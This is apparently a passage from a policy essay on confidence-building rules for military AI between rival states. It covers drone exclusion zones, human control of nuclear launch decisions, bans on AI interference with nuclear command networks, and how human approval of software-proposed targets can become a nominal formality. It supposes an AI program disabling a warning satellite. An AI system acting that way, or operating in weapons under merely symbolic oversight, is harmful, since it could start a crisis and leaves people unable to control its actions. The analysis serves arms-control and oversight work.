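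Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone or an airliner route. A patrol could easily spot a drone there but might not be able to tell whether an operator was controlling it, so a ban on all uncrewed craft would be easier to check. The places that most need such a ban are also the hardest to agree on, because staying out might look like giving up a territorial claim. A and B could write into their agreement that keeping drones away from the island does not affect who owns it.

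A clear rule can hold even during a fight. Indian and Chinese soldiers clashed on their disputed border in 2020 but mostly did not use firearms, in keeping with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths. The agreements did not prevent the clash, but because a gunshot is easy to recognize, both sides could tell the fight was still limited without exchanging messages.

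Markings are less promising. A drone could carry lights, paint or a radio beacon to show how much it can do without an operator, but its owner could mark it falsely, just as a government could lie about an automated launch system. Many systems also have several modes, and an operator can switch modes in a second, which could make a painted marking inaccurate.

Even good rules may fail in a serious crisis. Scenario exercises suggest that confidence-building measures may be ineffective once such a crisis has begun, according to War on the Rocks. A government that expects war within hours gains little from a reputation for obeying the rules. Rules are more useful earlier, when they can keep a malfunction from starting a crisis.

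### Limits on AI in nuclear operations

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that American and Chinese experts had already reached the same view in unofficial talks. The statement includes no means of verification, and a rival could not detect a violation by watching missiles or submarines.

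Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that cheating on such a pledge would do little harm, because most governments would make it only if they already intended to keep people in charge. For the same reason, the pledge gives a rival little new evidence of a government's intentions. A state that feared an attack could kill its leaders might want automatic retaliation. Keeping the pledge would be a real sacrifice for that state, so it would have the strongest reason to refuse, or to sign and cheat.

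The statement also covers only the final decision. Software could still detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president to approve or reject it.

Other proposals would protect *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the systems used to warn, order and control nuclear forces. An AI program that disabled a warning satellite could make a government think that missiles would follow. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggests that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. His proposal appears in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese experts led by Melanie Sisson and published in 2025. In 2026, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang also proposed protecting NC3 from AI-initiated attacks.

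A Soviet-American agreement of 1989, printed by the United Nations (1990), is a partial precedent. It prohibited interfering with command networks in ways that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. A side that detected interference could notify the other, which had to stop it if its own forces were the cause.

A ban limited to AI would be difficult to apply because B might find an intruder in its network and be unable to tell whether a person or a program had broken in. A ban on all interference with NC3 would avoid that problem, but obeying it would mean giving up more. Some satellites carry both nuclear and conventional messages, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University points out in the same exchange, so A would have to spare a satellite that was helping B fight a conventional war.

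A would also need to know which systems to avoid. B could provide a list, but the list would show A where to attack. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe this as a general obstacle to arms control, since the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. B could begin by listing large radars and warning satellites that A already knows about. A could then block its own cyber programs from touching them, and the block would work during a crisis without either side sending a message.

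The table applies three tests to these rules.

| Rule | Can a rival observe compliance? | Does it work without communication? | Does obeying it cost a military advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones keep a fixed distance | Yes, by radar | Yes | Some surveillance |
| Autonomous systems fire second | Only in an encounter | Yes, if both define firing the same way | Yes, if the first shot could decide a fight |
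| No uncrewed craft in a named area | Yes, with regular patrols | Yes | Depends on the area |
| Markings show autonomy | The marking, but not its accuracy | Yes | Little, though lying may help |
| Humans decide on nuclear use | No | Yes | Little, if nuclear forces can survive an attack |
| No interference with NC3 | Partly, if the victim detects it | Yes, if both know what to avoid | Yes, in a conventional war |

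Rules that set fixed distances or close off areas do best. The two nuclear rules address a much greater danger, but a government would largely have to trust that its rival was following them.

### Votes and summits

Wider agreements have attracted many governments, but often not those with the most powerful militaries. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for military AI at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China declined.

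The United Nations has seen a similar split. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to five. A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against both.

None of these texts is legally binding. They may help officials who want more careful testing to argue for it within their own governments, which Horowitz and Scharre see as one benefit of public principles. But a commander cannot use them to predict what a rival's drone will do if the rival has not signed, and most are too general to help even if it has.

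### A person with seconds to approve

Many of these commitments depend on the phrase "human control", which a government can nominally satisfy by having someone press a button. Sun warns that in many systems the person's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight."

Suppose software sends an officer 40 proposed targets an hour, and checking each one properly takes five minutes. That is 200 minutes of work every hour, so he must either leave most of the targets unapproved or approve them without a proper check. If his commander expects 40 strikes an hour, he will probably approve them. Four officers sharing the work would each have 50 minutes of checking to do per hour, so they could check every target properly.

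A stricter definition would count an attack as under *meaningful human control* only if a person with authority to refuse it has enough time to understand the proposal and check it against evidence from outside the software. It would also require that the weapon not fire if time runs out, because when a system fires unless someone objects, any delay counts as approval.

Militaries could test whether their officers meet this standard by secretly adding false targets to exercises. If officers reject all 59 false targets in a test that resembles real operations, their commanders can be 95 percent confident that the officers would catch more than 95 percent of similar errors. An officer who approves half of the false targets is not in control, even if the procedure requires his approval. Kahl suggests that governments exchange their testing principles and records without sharing code, which would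 give a rival some evidence that the officers' role is real.

The definition would not suit every weapon. An agreement should openly exempt automatic defenses against incoming missiles, because a person does not control each shot. The definition would better suit routine encounters, which often last long enough for an officer to look at the evidence and ask a superior. Kahl proposes that during air intercepts and the shadowing of ships in peacetime, American and Chinese forces use weapons only after a person has authorized it.

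Nuclear decisions are harder. Leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, but only minutes if they plan to launch before incoming missiles land, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI could help a president compare options more carefully in those minutes. This is a good reason not to ban all AI advice, but a president with six minutes and no way to check the software's warning does not meet the stricter definition, even if the advice is excellent.

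Another War on the Rocks article proposes replacing general promises of human oversight with a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. That probability would include errors that people fail to catch as well as errors made by machines. Proving that a country had met the limit would be hard. Showing by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 simulated years without an accidental launch, and the simulations would have to resemble real crises.

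Giving the president more time would be a more reliable solution. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A government whose submarines can survive an attack could adopt a rule against launching on warning alone.
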